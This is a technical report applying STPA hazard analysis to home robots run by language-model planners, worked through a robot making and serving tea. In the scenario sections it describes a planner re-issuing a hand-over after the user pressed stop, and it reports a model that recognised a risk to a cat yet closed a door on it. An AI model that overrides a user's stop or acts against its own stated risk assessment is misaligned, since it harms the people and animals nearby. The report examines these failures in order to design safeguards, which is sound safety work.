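# STPA Analysis of Unsafe Control Actions in Home Robots Directed by Language Models

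## What STPA is and how a language model directs a home robot

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a hazard analysis method that engineers use to work out how a system could injure someone or destroy something, ideally before they build it. Most older methods start from the ways a system's parts can break, whereas STPA starts from the commands that people and software give and the feedback they rely on when giving them. Nancy Leveson of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology developed the method. It is widely used in aviation, and Google has tried it on the reliability of its services, according to *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025).

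The robots in this report work in ordinary homes. A person says what they want, a large language model turns the request into a series of steps, and other software moves the arms and wheels. Such a robot can leave a knife within a child's reach even when nothing breaks, because the model can choose a bad step that the robot then carries out correctly. STPA is built around commands, so it is an obvious candidate for analysing these robots.

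### Accidents in which nothing breaks

STPA assumes that accidents can happen even when every component works as required. Leveson and Thomas (2018), in their handbook for the method, give the example of the Mars Polar Lander. Its software was supposed to shut off the descent engines when sensors in the legs signalled a landing, but the sensors also produced a brief false signal when the legs unfolded in flight. Engineers could have expected this signal, but nobody had included it in the software requirements, and the software cut the engines about 40 metres above the ground. Thomas (2024), in *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, notes that the vibration from the unfolding legs was within the design limits, the sensors sent their signal as required, and the computer shut down the engines as specified.

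A more everyday case, in which it is hard to identify a part that failed, comes from Washington State's car ferries. A rental company had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled any car that moved while its engine was off. The ferries' motion triggered the devices, which disabled the rental cars on board, and ferry service stopped until enough tow trucks arrived to pull them ashore.

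Leveson's accident model, STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), generalises from such cases. It treats safety as a property of how the parts interact, which can't be determined by examining any one part alone. In the handbook's example, if every airline flew whatever schedule and route suited it best, the sky over a large airport at five in the afternoon would be chaos, so someone with authority over the airlines has to keep the aircraft apart. STAMP therefore treats safety as a control problem. People, software, procedures or regulators must keep the system's behaviour within limits, and an accident means that they did not. Broken parts are one of several possible causes. Leveson based the STPA procedure on this theory.

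The older approach divides a system into parts, estimates how often each part fails and combines the results. Leveson and Thomas accept that it works when the parts behave independently, and that this was close enough to true of the electromechanical machines for which engineers devised it. They object to applying it to software and people. A valve fails at random, at a measurable rate, but a program that contains a wrong requirement does the same wrong thing whenever the same circumstances recur, which a failure rate describes poorly.

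### The four steps, applied to an aircraft's brakes

The handbook explains the method using an airliner's wheel brakes, and a simplified version of that example is enough to show how it works. The crew arms the autobrake before landing, and a computer applies the brakes after touchdown.

The analyst begins with losses, which are the outcomes that the people concerned want to prevent. In the aircraft example, these are death or injury and damage to the aircraft. The analyst then identifies hazards. A hazard in STPA is a state of the whole system that leads to a loss under worst-case conditions, such as "the aircraft comes too close to other objects on the ground", which can be refined into "deceleration after landing is insufficient". "Brake failure" is a possible cause of a hazard, not a hazard itself, and naming a part this early narrows the search for causes. "Aircraft in flight" is not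 a hazard because it is not a state anyone wants to prevent. To get a safety constraint, the analyst restates the hazard as a requirement, such as that the aircraft must slow at a stated rate within a stated time of touchdown.

The next step is to draw the control structure, a diagram of the commands each controller sends and the feedback it receives. Commands run down the page and feedback runs up. The crew is at the top and can arm the autobrake, press the pedals or switch off the brake computer. The computer commands the brakes. It receives wheel speeds and a signal from a switch that detects weight on the wheels, while the crew receives fault indications. Every controller also has a process model, which is what a pilot believes, or what the software has recorded, about the state of the thing under control ("we have landed"). An arrow shows that a command can be sent, but the command may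 not be obeyed. Drawing the diagram can itself reveal problems, such as a controller that lacks the feedback it needs, or two controllers that can send conflicting commands to the same device.

The analyst then looks for unsafe control actions (UCAs). A UCA is a command that leads to a hazard in a stated context, which can happen in four ways.

| Type of UCA | Example: the autobrake's brake command |
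|---|---|
| The controller does not give the command | No brake command during the landing roll, although the crew has armed the autobrake |
| The controller gives the command, and giving it is hazardous | A brake command during a normal take-off |
| The command comes too early, too late or out of order | A brake command that comes too long after touchdown |
| The command stops too soon or lasts too long | Braking that ends before the aircraft has slowed to taxiing speed |

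The last type applies only to commands that have a duration. A command with the wrong amount or direction, such as too little braking or lopsided braking, falls under the second type. Leveson and Thomas call the four types provably complete, but this completeness covers only the types. An analyst can still miss contexts in which a command is unsafe, and finding those contexts is most of the difficulty.

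A properly written UCA has five parts. In "the autobrake provides the brake command during a normal take-off", the source is the autobrake, the type is "provides", the control action is the brake command and the context is the normal take-off. The fifth part is a link to a listed hazard, in this case deceleration after the aircraft passes the highest speed at which the crew can safely abandon the take-off. The context is necessary because braking is unsafe only in some conditions. It must also describe the actual conditions. "When the computer wrongly registers a landing" instead explains why the command might occur, which is analysed in the next step.

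Analysts keep an unsafe control action (UCA) on the list even where a safeguard exists. The crew can brake by hand if the autobrake does nothing, but analysts consider the worst case, in which the crew reacts late or the manual system also fails. The list therefore does not separate likely UCAs from unlikely ones, although analysts can rank them by the losses they lead to. Analysts then turn each UCA into a requirement that rules it out, such as that the autobrake must not command braking during a normal take-off.

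The last step is to write loss scenarios, which explain why a UCA would occur. Suppose the autobrake gives no command during the landing roll. The anti-skid function may have made the wheel-speed reading drop briefly to zero, so the software recorded the aircraft as stopped. Or the runway may have been wet, so the wheels slid without spinning up and the software still recorded the aircraft as airborne. A third possibility is that the computer failed, since STPA considers component failures at this step. Scenarios must also cover correct commands that are not carried out, such as when the computer sends a braking command but a wiring error prevents it from reaching the actuator.

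Thomas has since proposed sorting scenarios into four classes by where the control loop first goes wrong: the controller acts unsafely on correct feedback, the feedback is wrong, a correct command does not get through, or the command arrives but the controlled equipment does not respond correctly. Thomas says the scheme makes gaps easier to notice but takes longer to teach. The distinction between the first two classes is useful for a robot with cameras, because a better camera will not help if the image shows the child and the software puts the knife down anyway.

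The four steps of STPA do not depend on how a controller works internally. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) applies the same steps to systems that contain a machine-learning model, and includes training, human oversight and government regulation as controllers in the control structure.

### FMEA, fault trees, HAZOP and SHARD

Four other methods serve as points of comparison. The easiest way to tell them apart is by the question that the analyst asks.

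In Failure Modes and Effects Analysis (FMEA), the analyst takes each part in turn and lists how it could fail and what would follow. A wheel-speed sensor, for example, might send nothing or stick at one value, and each possibility gets its own line with its effects. *Traceable LLM-Generated Hazard Scenarios for Operational Safety Analysis of Aviation Systems* (2026) describes a closely related method, which also ranks failures by how critical they are, as a bottom-up approach. Teams often give each failure a numerical score. *Towards Efficient Certification of Maritime Remote Operation Centers* (2025) explains the usual one, a "risk priority number" that depends on how probable a failure is, how serious it is, and how easily someone would detect it.

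Fault tree analysis (FTA) works backwards from one unwanted event, such as an aircraft not stopping before the end of the runway, to the combinations of faults that could produce it. The tree branches downwards through "and" and "or". For example, braking is lost if both the autobrake and the manual system fail, and either failure may have several causes. An FMEA table shows such combinations badly because it takes failures one at a time.

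In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a team considers what would happen if a process departed from the way its designers intend it to run. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026) dates the technique to the 1960s. It is a structured form of brainstorming, prompted by guide words. The current international guide is IEC's *Hazard and operability studies (HAZOP studies)* (2016), and a summary of IEC's 2001 edition gives "no", "more", "less" and "reverse" as examples of guide words. Applied to liquid in a pipe, these words yield no flow, too much flow, too little flow and backflow. A broken pump could cause any of these, but so could an operator's mistake or a poor design, which is why HAZOP is not purely component-based. Leveson and Thomas group it with the methods that trace chains of events, but note that its events are deviations rather than failures.

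SHARD (Software Hazard Analysis and Resolution in Design) applies this idea to software. Pumfrey (1999), in *The Principled Design of Computer System Safety Analyses*, developed it at the University of York as a variant of HAZOP. The analyst asks whether each flow of information in the software's design could be omitted, unwanted, early, late or wrong in value. These deviations are similar to the four types of UCA. STPA mainly adds the diagram of controllers and feedback, the stated context and the process model. It also treats people as controllers in the same way as software, whereas Pumfrey left combining technical and human-factors analysis in SHARD to future work.

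Whether STPA finds problems that other methods miss depends on the kind of method it is compared with. An unsafe command that never appears in an FMEA table might readily turn up in a SHARD study. Leveson and Thomas report that STPA has found everything the traditional methods found and more, at lower cost, but they developed the method.

### The layered robot

Robots that take spoken requests commonly have several layers of software. The user instructs a planner, a language model that often accepts images as well as text. The planner chooses from a list of ready-made behaviours, called skills, such as "grasp" or "go to", and a low-level controller turns the chosen skill into motion. *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026) places SayCan among the early systems of this type. SayCan combined a language model's estimate of which skill was relevant with a learned estimate of which skill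 was feasible at that moment. The division of labour has changed little. In the recent *τ0-VLA* (2026) design, the upper layer still decides which subtask is appropriate, and the lower layer determines how to execute it.

Pixel, a wheeled robot with two arms and a human-like upper body, is a well-documented current example. Tao, Liu and colleagues built it at Carnegie Mellon University for less than $15,000 (*Pixel*, 2026). Its planner, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash, receives the user's spoken request and an image from the camera in the robot's head, and assembles a plan from a fixed library of skills. Each skill has a description, a set instruction for the layer below, and success criteria that a camera can check. Because the planner may use only these skills, it can detect requests that the robot does not support. The robot presents the plan to the user and does not move until the user confirms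 it.

The robot executes one skill at a time. A learned policy takes images from the head and both wrists, together with the short instruction, and predicts paths for the two grippers and the head. A whole-body controller converts these paths into joint positions and a base speed 200 times a second. In STPA, the policy and the whole-body controller together make up the low-level controller. The avoidance terms that Tao and colleagues describe for the whole-body controller steer the robot's joints away from their limits and discourage its arms from hitting each other. Keeping clear of a person or a hot pan therefore seems to depend largely on what the policy has learned and on choices made at higher levels of control.

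While a skill runs, the planner judges whether it has succeeded from only a few images: one from the start, one from an intermediate moment, a recent one and the latest. If progress stalls repeatedly, or the monitoring detects an unsafe condition, the robot pauses and asks aloud for help. The user can also pause, stop or revise the plan by voice at any time. A speech-recognition model must process a spoken "stop" before it takes effect, so an analyst would include that model in the command's path.

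A plan in such a system reads like a short program. *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks* (Zhang, Qu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot told "Place down the knife, a child is nearby." One plan moves the robot to the table and puts the knife on it. Another opens a drawer, puts the knife inside and closes it. Both achieve the goal, and a sound low-level controller would perform either without error. Putting a knife on a table is normally harmless, so the danger comes entirely from the context. The corresponding UCA is that the planner provides "place the knife on the table" while a child is near the table.

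Commands can also be unsafe because the layers run at very different speeds. Gao and colleagues observe that a language model may take seconds to reach a decision while physical control needs much faster updates, and that the model's guidance can become outdated in between. *PAIR* (Pyo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) simulates a home where the robot consults its planner every five seconds. With a controller as fast as Pixel's, that would leave a thousand motion updates between decisions. If a child walks up to the table during that interval, a command that was safe when the planner gave it has lasted too long.

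### A single model from image to motion

A vision-language-action (VLA) model instead works without a separate planner, turning camera images and an instruction directly into robot motion. In *Vision-Language-Action Safety*, Li, Yin and colleagues (2026) say these models are becoming the dominant approach for general-purpose robots and divide them into three parts: a visual encoder that turns the image into features, a language model that combines these with the instruction, and an action decoder that produces the commands. Gao and colleagues explain that in some well-known models, a command is seven numbers: three for the shift of the hand, three for its rotation and one for the gripper. Many newer models output a short sequence of commands at once, and the robot carries out part of it before the model processes new images.

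The two designs can be combined, with a VLA model serving as the lower layer beneath a planner. *What Matters in Orchestrating Robot Policies* (2026) gives the main reason for doing this, which is that training a vision-language model on robot motion often damages the reasoning it had before, so that it cannot recombine its skills for a new task. Some systems do both jobs in a single model. π0.5, for example, writes out a subtask in words ("pick up the plate") and then generates the motion.

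Pyo and colleagues compared the arrangements directly on 40 household tasks drawn from a survey of what people would ask a robot to do. They ran two VLA models alone, then under a planner, then under a planner that could also operate smart appliances through their software interfaces. None of the six combinations completed any of the 120 test episodes. The better VLA model finished about the same share of subtasks alone (14.7%) as with the planner (14.0%). Even when the researchers supplied correct plans and access to the appliances' interfaces, more than 90% of failed runs stopped at moving around, grasping or operating a door. Planning was also weak, since the best planner completed only 57.3% of its plan even when the researchers replaced the robot's body with a perfect one.

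These figures come from a simulation with a low-cost robot and fairly little training data, and physical robots can do better on tasks they have practised. Pixel's learned policies, each trained for one task, averaged about 80% progress on six household tasks. Still, when a low-level controller often fails to carry out correct commands, the half of STPA's last step that deals with such failures matters. The simulation's clock stops while the models compute, so it leaves out late commands caused by a slow planner.

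Giving the planner access to appliances also changes the control structure. If the planner can start the oven through the oven's software interface, it no longer needs to use the robot's hand. The oven can then receive commands through both that interface and its own control panel.

The choice between the two designs determines which commands an STPA analyst can list. The planner in a layered robot issues commands in words from a readable list, so software or a person can check "place the knife on the table" before anything moves. In a VLA model used alone, the user's sentence is the last command in words, and the model then outputs a stream of numbers. The analyst can still draw the model as a controller and state that it must not leave a knife near a child. But the robot never issues a separate command to put the knife down, so a check would have to recognise the act from the motion, when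 the arm is already moving.

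## A worked analysis of a robot asked to make and serve tea

An older person who lives alone with a cat tells a home robot, "Make me tea and bring it to my chair." The analysis below applies all four steps of STPA to this request. It is an illustration written for this report, and no manufacturer has checked it against a product. No published STPA appears to include a user, a language-model planner and a low-level controller in one control structure.

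Some published analyses cover part of this case. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues, 2022) examined a planned flight test in which a neural network flies one aircraft in formation with another. A software filter overrides the network near safety limits, and a pilot on board can take over at any time. The system has no language model. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) adapted the steps of STPA to a language-model agent that reschedules meetings and has no body. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* covers a physical robot without a language-model planner.

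### Losses, hazards and the temperature of tea

The imagined robot has wheels, one arm, cameras and a force sensor in its wrist. Its skills include "fill kettle", "pour", "go to" and "hand over". The electric kettle has no link to the robot's software, so the robot has to press its lever. The user wears a stop button on a cord.

The losses are:

- L-1: injury to the user or the cat
- L-2: damage to the home
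- L-3: the user is left without help they need

An analyst could easily forget L-3. Without it, the safest robot would be one that refuses to make tea.

Four hazards lead to these losses:

- H-1: liquid hot enough to scald is where it could spill on the user or the cat [L-1]
- H-2: the robot, or something it holds, is pressing on or trapping the user or the cat [L-1]
- H-3: heat or liquid is reaching parts of the home that it can damage [L-1, L-2]
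- H-4: the user is relying on the robot for help that it is not giving [L-3]

The word "scald" in H-1 needs a numerical definition. *Impact of Very Hot Drink Consumption Habits, Age, and Sex* reports that people often serve hot drinks at 71 to 85 °C. *Modeling Skin Injury from Hot Spills on Clothing* (Log, 2017) calculates the skin damage when a hot drink soaks the cloth over a thigh. On its index of cumulative damage to skin cells, 0.53 marks a superficial burn and 1.0 marks a burn that extends into the second layer of skin. Water gave 0.23 at 80 °C, 0.97 at 85 °C and 4.27 at 90 °C.

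Those figures may make 80 °C look safer than it is, because a tipped mug would spill more water than Log modelled. Log included only as much water as the cloth could hold, and warns that a larger spill burns more severely at lower temperatures. *Preventable Burns from Domestic Tap Water* reports that in hot tap water at 60 °C, an adult can suffer deep burns after three seconds and burns through the full thickness of the skin after five. A cautious analyst would therefore set the limit below 60 °C. The robot would have to let the tea cool, or add cold water or milk, before going near the chair, though the user may well complain. The exact figure should come from a burns specialist, and Leveson and Thomas mark such numbers "TBD" in their examples.

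### Ten control actions and three gaps in the feedback

In the control structure below, the numbers mark the control actions. Arrows pointing up are feedback.

```
+------------------------------------------------------------------+
|                               USER                               |
+------------------------------------------------------------------+
  | 1 instruct                ^ plan, questions     |           ^
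  | 2 approve or reject plan  | and progress,       |           |
  | 3 cancel                  | read aloud          |           |
  v                           |                     |           |
+----------------------------------------+          | 4 press   | stop
|        PLANNER (language model)        |          |   stop    | light
+----------------------------------------+          |           |
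  | 5 call a skill            ^ skill finished      |           |
  | 6 set speed, force and    | or failed,          |           |
  |   target                  | camera images       |           |
  | 7 abort a skill           |                     |           |
  v                           |                     v           |
+------------------------------------------------------------------+
|                       LOW-LEVEL CONTROLLER                       |
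+------------------------------------------------------------------+
  | 8 move                    ^ joint positions, wrist force,
  | 9 open or close gripper   | contact, camera images
  | 10 protective stop        |
  v                           |
+------------------------------------------------------------------+
|          ROBOT BODY, acting on the kettle, mug and room          |
+------------------------------------------------------------------+
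```

The user can stop the robot by pressing a button or by saying "stop", and the two methods seem equivalent to the user. The button signals the low-level controller directly. A spoken "stop" is a form of "cancel", so it passes through speech recognition and the planner before the robot responds. The low-level controller can also trigger a protective stop by itself, for example when it detects an unexpected contact, and the robot then freezes where it is.

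Leveson and Thomas derive feedback from each controller's responsibilities and the information it needs to fulfil them. Applying this method to the tea robot exposes three gaps before the analyst writes any UCAs. The planner is supposed to serve tea only when it is cool enough, but nothing measures the temperature. It is also supposed to leave the kettle off, but can check this only from camera images. When a skill ends early, the planner receives the message "failed", which doesn't indicate whether the gripper slipped or the user pressed stop.

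Gao and colleagues point out that STPA cannot guarantee a complete model of the system. This diagram, for example, does not include a visiting neighbour who might switch the kettle on again.

### Fifteen unsafe control actions

Ten control actions with four UCA types each make 40 combinations to check, and the software in *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) creates a slot for each one so that none is missed. Some slots stay empty. For example, pressing stop has no duration, so it cannot last too long. Other slots hold several UCAs. The table lists 15 UCAs that together cover all ten control actions. A full analysis would have more, and would grow with each added task or object.

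| UCA | Type | Command and context | Hazards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Out of order | The user gives a new instruction before the robot has put down a full kettle | H-1, H-3 |
| 2 | Given | The user approves a plan that ends in a hand-over on a day when they cannot grip a full mug | H-1 |
| 3 | Given | The user cancels the task while the kettle is heating | H-3 |
| 4 | Not given | The user does not press stop while the arm is pinning them in the chair | H-2 |
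| 5 | Given | The user presses stop while the robot is pouring from the kettle | H-1, H-3 |
| 6 | Not given | The planner does not call "switch off kettle" when the robot is leaving the kitchen and the kettle is on | H-3 |
| 7 | Given | The planner calls "hand over" while the tea is hot enough to scald | H-1 |
| 8 | Too late | The planner calls "put mug on side table" after the cat has lain down there | H-1 |
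| 9 | Too long | The planner keeps the speed it set for an empty gripper after the robot has picked up a full mug | H-1, H-3 |
| 10 | Too late | The planner aborts "hand over" several seconds after the user says "stop", while scalding tea is moving over their lap | H-1 |
| 11 | Given | The low-level controller moves the arm after the user has pressed stop and reached for the mug | H-1, H-2 |
| 12 | Too early | The low-level controller opens the gripper before the user has hold of the mug | H-1, H-3 |
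| 13 | Too long | The low-level controller keeps the gripper closed after the user has taken hold and started to pull | H-1, H-3 |
| 14 | Given | The low-level controller makes a protective stop while scalding tea is above the user's lap | H-1 |
| 15 | Too long | The low-level controller maintains a protective stop in the kitchen doorway after the obstacle has gone | H-4 |

Handing over the mug while the tea is scalding is unsafe (UCA-7), but the same action ten minutes later would be what the user asked for. The request is also ambiguous, since "bring it to my chair" could mean into the user's hand or onto the side table. The survey *AI Agent Systems* (2026) warns that an ambiguous instruction can give a robot the wrong objective unless it asks for clarification. Here, the robot's interpretation determines whether a person with a weak grip has to take a full mug from it.

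The user can reject such a plan, but approval is a weak safeguard. Doshi and colleagues note that people who receive too many confirmation requests get used to them. Someone who has approved the tea plan every afternoon for a year is unlikely to listen to it closely on the day their hands are bad (UCA-2).

Releasing the mug safely is hard. *How do Humans take an Object from a Robot* (2025) describes a robot that opened its gripper once the person pulled with a force of 3 newtons, about the weight of 300 grams. It also opened the gripper if nobody had pulled that hard within 10 seconds of its request. If the robot were handing a mug of tea to a user who had dozed off, that timer would produce UCA-12 every time.

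A pull is also ambiguous, because a light touch from below can look the same to a force sensor as a firm grasp. In *Active Contact Sensing for Robust Robot-to-Human Object Handover* (Li, Shao and Hsu, 2026), the robot made small probing movements before letting go. It opened the gripper only when its model showed, at 99% confidence, that the person could carry half the object's weight and resist a small push both up and down. In tests with 12 people and 30 rigid objects, 97.5% of hand-overs succeeded, over 30% more than with either of two common release rules. At one cup a day, that rate would still leave about nine failed hand-overs a year, though not all of them would be spills. But the method takes no account of liquid, and probing a brim-full mug by moving it up and down could itself spill the tea.

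The command that sets the target can go wrong here too. In *LLM-Handover* (2025), a robot offered a mug with the handle correctly turned towards the person, but the mug was upside down because the software had no rule about which way up it should be. This did no harm, but a full mug would have spilled on the way.

Some field evidence suggests that these UCAs are realistic. Wen collected 126 events involving humanoid robots in industrial tasks from research papers, company reports and online videos (*Toward Machine Risk Perception*, 2026). Twelve were crushing or pinching injuries or near-injuries at a hand-over, typically preceded by a mismatch in timing, an unsteady grip or a blocked view. Eleven were dropped objects or tools, and six were mishaps when a robot stopped or restarted. Because Wen gathered whatever events people had published or filmed, the counts don't measure how often such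 events happen per hour of work, let alone in homes.

The spoken "stop" (UCA-10) fails because it takes effect too late. The sentence has to end, the speech recogniser has to produce text, and the planner may still be generating something else. In Log's calculation for an 85 °C spill, removing the soaked cloth after 2.5 seconds reduced the damage index from 0.97 to 0.48, but removing it after 5 seconds reduced it only to 0.83. A stop that takes four seconds therefore uses up most of the time in which anyone could still do much to limit the harm from a spill. An obvious remedy is a small, separate recogniser that listens for that one word and acts directly on the low-level controller, as the button does.

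But pressing the button can leave the user in danger. Wen observes that force limits, emergency stops and safety zones all assume that halting the robot deals with the danger. A halted arm holding a tilted kettle goes on pouring (UCA-5), and one halted above a lap leaves a person who may not be able to get up sitting under a mug of scalding tea (UCA-14). Designers could let the robot withdraw the mug after a stop, but then it would move just after the user told it not to, when the user may be reaching for the mug. It is better to have the robot approach from the side and keep the mug over the table instead of the person. Tilting the kettle can't be avoided, because pouring requires it, so bringing the kettle upright is probably the one movement that a stop should permit.

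### Why three of these commands would occur

The last step is to explain the UCAs. *STPA Step 4 Building Formal Scenarios* (Thomas, 2024) lists ways a process model can become wrong. It may start from an unconfirmed default, miss an update, or receive one that is misleading or too late.

In UCA-6, the robot leaves the kettle on. According to the planner's prompt, the kettle switches itself off when the water boils. This is normally true, but kettles of this kind rely on steam reaching a heat-sensitive switch. If the robot leaves the lid ajar after filling the kettle, the steam can escape without tripping the switch. The robot then detects boiling water through its camera, pours, and puts the kettle back on its base, where it starts heating again because the lever is still down. The planner now records the kettle as off, and the next step in its plan is "go to chair". No part has failed. Leveson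 and Thomas describe a common flaw in which a controller assumes that an earlier command worked, and say it matters most where no feedback would show otherwise. Many kettles also cut out when they boil dry, but UCA-6 stays on the list despite that safeguard, as in the aircraft example with manual brakes.

The resulting safety constraint is that the planner must treat the kettle as on until up-to-date feedback shows that it is off, and must not send the robot out of the kitchen before then. This requires a source of feedback, such as a plug that measures current. Software can then enforce the rule without relying on the language model to remember it. Doshi and colleagues propose this kind of enforcement for their calendar agent: a separate program intercepts every tool call and blocks it, allows it, requires a particular follow-up or asks the user. One of their rules requires an email to every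 participant after each change to a meeting, and a rule requiring "confirm kettle off" after each "switch on kettle" would have the same form. So far they have checked the idea in a formal model of a few tools, where it ruled out the leaks of private data they had defined. A real kitchen is less predictable than that model, and the kettle rule depends on the plug's reading being accurate.

In UCA-8, the robot is standing beside the chair with a mug of scalding tea when the planner receives an image of an empty side table. While the planner works out the next step, the cat jumps onto the table and settles there. Four seconds after the image, the planner calls "put mug on side table", and the low-level controller lowers the mug onto or next to the cat. The planner received no false report and its reasoning was sound, but its command was right only for the moment when the image was taken.

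A faster model would narrow the gap without closing it, since the cat can also arrive while the arm is moving. The constraint must therefore also apply to the low-level controller, which must not lower a hot object unless the target area is still clear when the movement begins and remains clear throughout. Many robots would need a design change to meet this constraint, because their low-level controllers cannot detect that an area is no longer clear. The controller could compare the table's current appearance with the planner's image. That would be enough without identifying a cat, though shadows would cause some false alarms.

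UCA-11, in which the arm moves after the user has pressed stop, occurs when two controllers issue conflicting commands to the same arm. The user presses the button because the mug is coming too close to their face. The low-level controller halts the arm and reports that "hand over" has failed. The planner is instructed to retry failed skills, which is sensible when a gripper has slipped, so it calls "hand over" again. The low-level controller is designed to follow the latest valid command, so it restarts the arm, which moves into the hand the user has put out to push the mug aside.

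Each of the three acted reasonably. Wen's typical sequence for stop and restart mishaps is similar: a delayed stop, a restart that overshoots and a mismatch in timing. The constraint is that once the user has pressed stop, the low-level controller must refuse all movement commands from the planner, except to right a tilted kettle, until the user releases the stop. The planner must also receive a message that the user pressed stop, so that it asks what is wrong instead of trying again. The message alone would not be enough, because the planner might send its retry before the message arrives.

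### Where a language model keeps its process model

In the kettle scenario, the process model is clearly wrong, but it is harder to locate. The autobrake software stores a value for "landed" or "not landed" that an engineer can look up. A language model has no such entry for "kettle off", and the equivalent information is spread over several places.

It includes the prompt, which lists the robot's skills and standing facts about the household, the description or image of the current scene, and memory, which includes a record of what the robot has done so far and any notes from earlier days. *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (2026) describes a program that screens commands before a robot plans anything. Its language model receives the command, a description of the scene, a profile of the user and a statement of what the robot can do. It also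 has instructions to flag anything unknown about the user rather than assume it is safe. With the same instructions, the tea robot would ask about the user's grip strength before the hand-over if the profile didn't mention it.

If the text has no information about whether the kettle is off, the planner still produces a plan, and the plan reflects what usually happens in its training data, where kettles switch themselves off. This is Thomas's unconfirmed default, except that nobody wrote it down. Leveson and Thomas separate a controller's model of the process it controls from the algorithm that uses that model to select actions. That separation breaks down for a language model because the same trained weights supply both.

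A workable convention is to treat all the text and images the planner receives as its process model, because people can read, log and correct them, and to treat the weights as a source of defaults that only testing can reveal. For example, an analyst could leave the kettle out of the scene description and see whether the planner checks the kettle. Errors in the process model and in the weights also need different repairs. A wrong line in the prompt needs editing, and an old image needs a time limit. A note in memory that the user "can hold a mug", written in the spring, needs an expiry date. A default in the weights is harder to remove, so it is more practical to override it with an explicit fact each time.

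Correcting the text does not guarantee safe commands, however. A model may describe a danger correctly and still act unsafely. In *Look Before You Jump In* (2026), GPT-6 Astra recognised the risk to a cat but closed the door on it when controlling the robot. In such a case, the feedback and the model's stated understanding are both correct. The remaining cause is how the model chooses commands, and only a check outside the model can catch an unsafe one.

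### When one model replaces planner and controller

If the manufacturer replaces both the planner and the low-level controller with a single vision-language-action model, three of the planner's control actions become internal to the network: calling skills, setting their limits and aborting them. Plan approval is also lost, unless the model writes out its subtasks as π0.5 does. The other six of the ten control actions remain, provided that the protective stop is kept.

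As with the knife and the child, an analyst can still state what the merged model must not do, but omissions are harder to identify. In the layered robot, a missing "switch off kettle" is a gap in a list of commands. In the merged one, the gripper never moves towards the lever, and no point in the stream of motion marks where it should have. Explaining a UCA is also harder. From a log of skill calls, an analyst can tell whether the planner ordered the hand-over too soon or the low-level controller misjudged the distance, but nobody can make that distinction with a single network.

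Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues (2026), in *RL-STPA*, worked on this problem with a simulated delivery drone whose policy, trained by trial and error, goes directly from observations to actions. They accept that such a system may have no individual control actions to list, so they keep the usual losses and hazards but divide the mission into phases (take-off and navigation, obstacle avoidance, landing) and test the policy in each one. The tests add disturbances in graded amounts, such as sensor noise, wind, a camera view up to half blocked, and images delayed by up to five frames. They use patterns in the failures in place of loss scenarios and change the training to remove them.

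The tea task divides into filling, boiling, pouring, carrying and handing over, so the method would transfer. But it loses the reasoning that leads from a command to the contexts in which that command is dangerous, because tests can find only problems caused by conditions the testers vary. A simulator can measure a drone's main hazard, which is coming within 25 centimetres of an obstacle. Testers would include a user who cannot grip a mug today only if somebody had already thought of that condition. Senczyszyn and colleagues acknowledge that their method gives no formal guarantees and that people still have to interpret the results.

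Merging has some advantages. A fast single model shortens the delay between image and movement, so the cat has less time to arrive, and there is no separate planner to retry a skill against the user's wishes. A manufacturer could also keep the stop button and the limits on force and speed in a separate, simple controller. The filter that Hobbs and colleagues analysed passes on the network's command if the aircraft will stay within its limits, and otherwise changes the command as little as possible. This approach suits limits that sensors can measure. A similar filter could hold a mug level and cap its speed, but it could not account for boiling water in the mug without a signal that the water was there.

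### The same robot in an FMEA

A short FMEA of the same robot starts from its parts. The last column shows which UCAs from the earlier table each failure would also reveal.

| Part | Failure | Effect | UCAs also reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gripper motor | Loses force, or jams shut | Mug falls, or user cannot take it | 12, 13 |
| Wrist force sensor | Reads a pull that is not there, or misses one | Gripper opens too early or too late | 12, 13 |
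| Camera | Image freezes | Planner works from an old scene | 8 |
| Contact sensor | False alarm | Robot freezes wherever it is and stays there | 14, 15 |
| Stop button | Contact does not close | Robot keeps moving after the user presses stop | 11 |
| Kettle's automatic switch | Sticks | Kettle goes on heating | 6 |
| Microphone | No signal | Robot does not respond to "stop" | 10 |
| Link to the planner | Slow or lost | "Stop" takes effect late or not at all | 10 |

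The FMEA identifies eight of the 15, which is more than a reader of the STPA literature might expect. But it identifies them by looking for faults, so the repairs it leads to address only those faults. The row on the kettle leads to a better switch, which does nothing about a lid left ajar. The row on the camera leads to software that detects a frozen image, but the image in the cat scenario was four seconds old, not frozen.

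The FMEA misses seven UCAs: the user's five, the scalding hand-over, and the speed setting that stays in force after the gripper is no longer empty. The scalding hand-over is the most instructive omission. The robot has no thermometer, and an FMEA cannot list the failure of a part the robot does not have. STPA found the gap because the planner lacked the information to carry out one of its responsibilities.

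The comparison is not a measurement, because the same author wrote both tables, the UCAs were written first, and a different choice of parts would have changed the count. For instance, a row for the wheel drive might have revealed the case in which the mug travels too fast. The FMEA was also quick, and it directly identified the faulty contact in the stop button. STPA finds this fault only in its last step, when the analyst considers correct commands that are not carried out.

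An engineer who prefers FMEA could object that the table needs only one more row, with the planner as the part, "wrong plan" as the failure, and scalding or fire as the effect. This row would nominally cover all five of the planner's UCAs.

Designers and testers can't use the row until somebody adds the condition that makes a plan wrong. "Hand over" is wrong when the tea is scalding and right when it has cooled. The team can split the row into entries such as "hands over while the tea is scalding" and "leaves the kitchen with the kettle on". The FMEA format allows this, and to that extent the objection is right. But the team would have found those entries by asking when each command is dangerous, not by asking how the planner can break. STPA prescribes the first question, and SHARD's guide words prompt a similar one.

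Even a well-divided row leaves out the cases in which the plan was sound. Putting the mug on the side table was a good plan when the planner received the image. Retrying a failed hand-over is good practice, and the protective stop above the lap is what the low-level controller's designers intended. To include these cases, the team would need rows for a wrong stop, a wrong approval and a wrong retry, each with its context, which would turn the table into a table of UCAs.

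Scoring would also be difficult. If the team uses risk priority numbers, it has to estimate the probability of a wrong plan, which depends on the wording of the request, the state of the kitchen and where the cat is. A single score for "wrong plan" would average minor errors, such as forgetting a teaspoon, with dangerous ones, such as leaving a kettle on in an empty kitchen.

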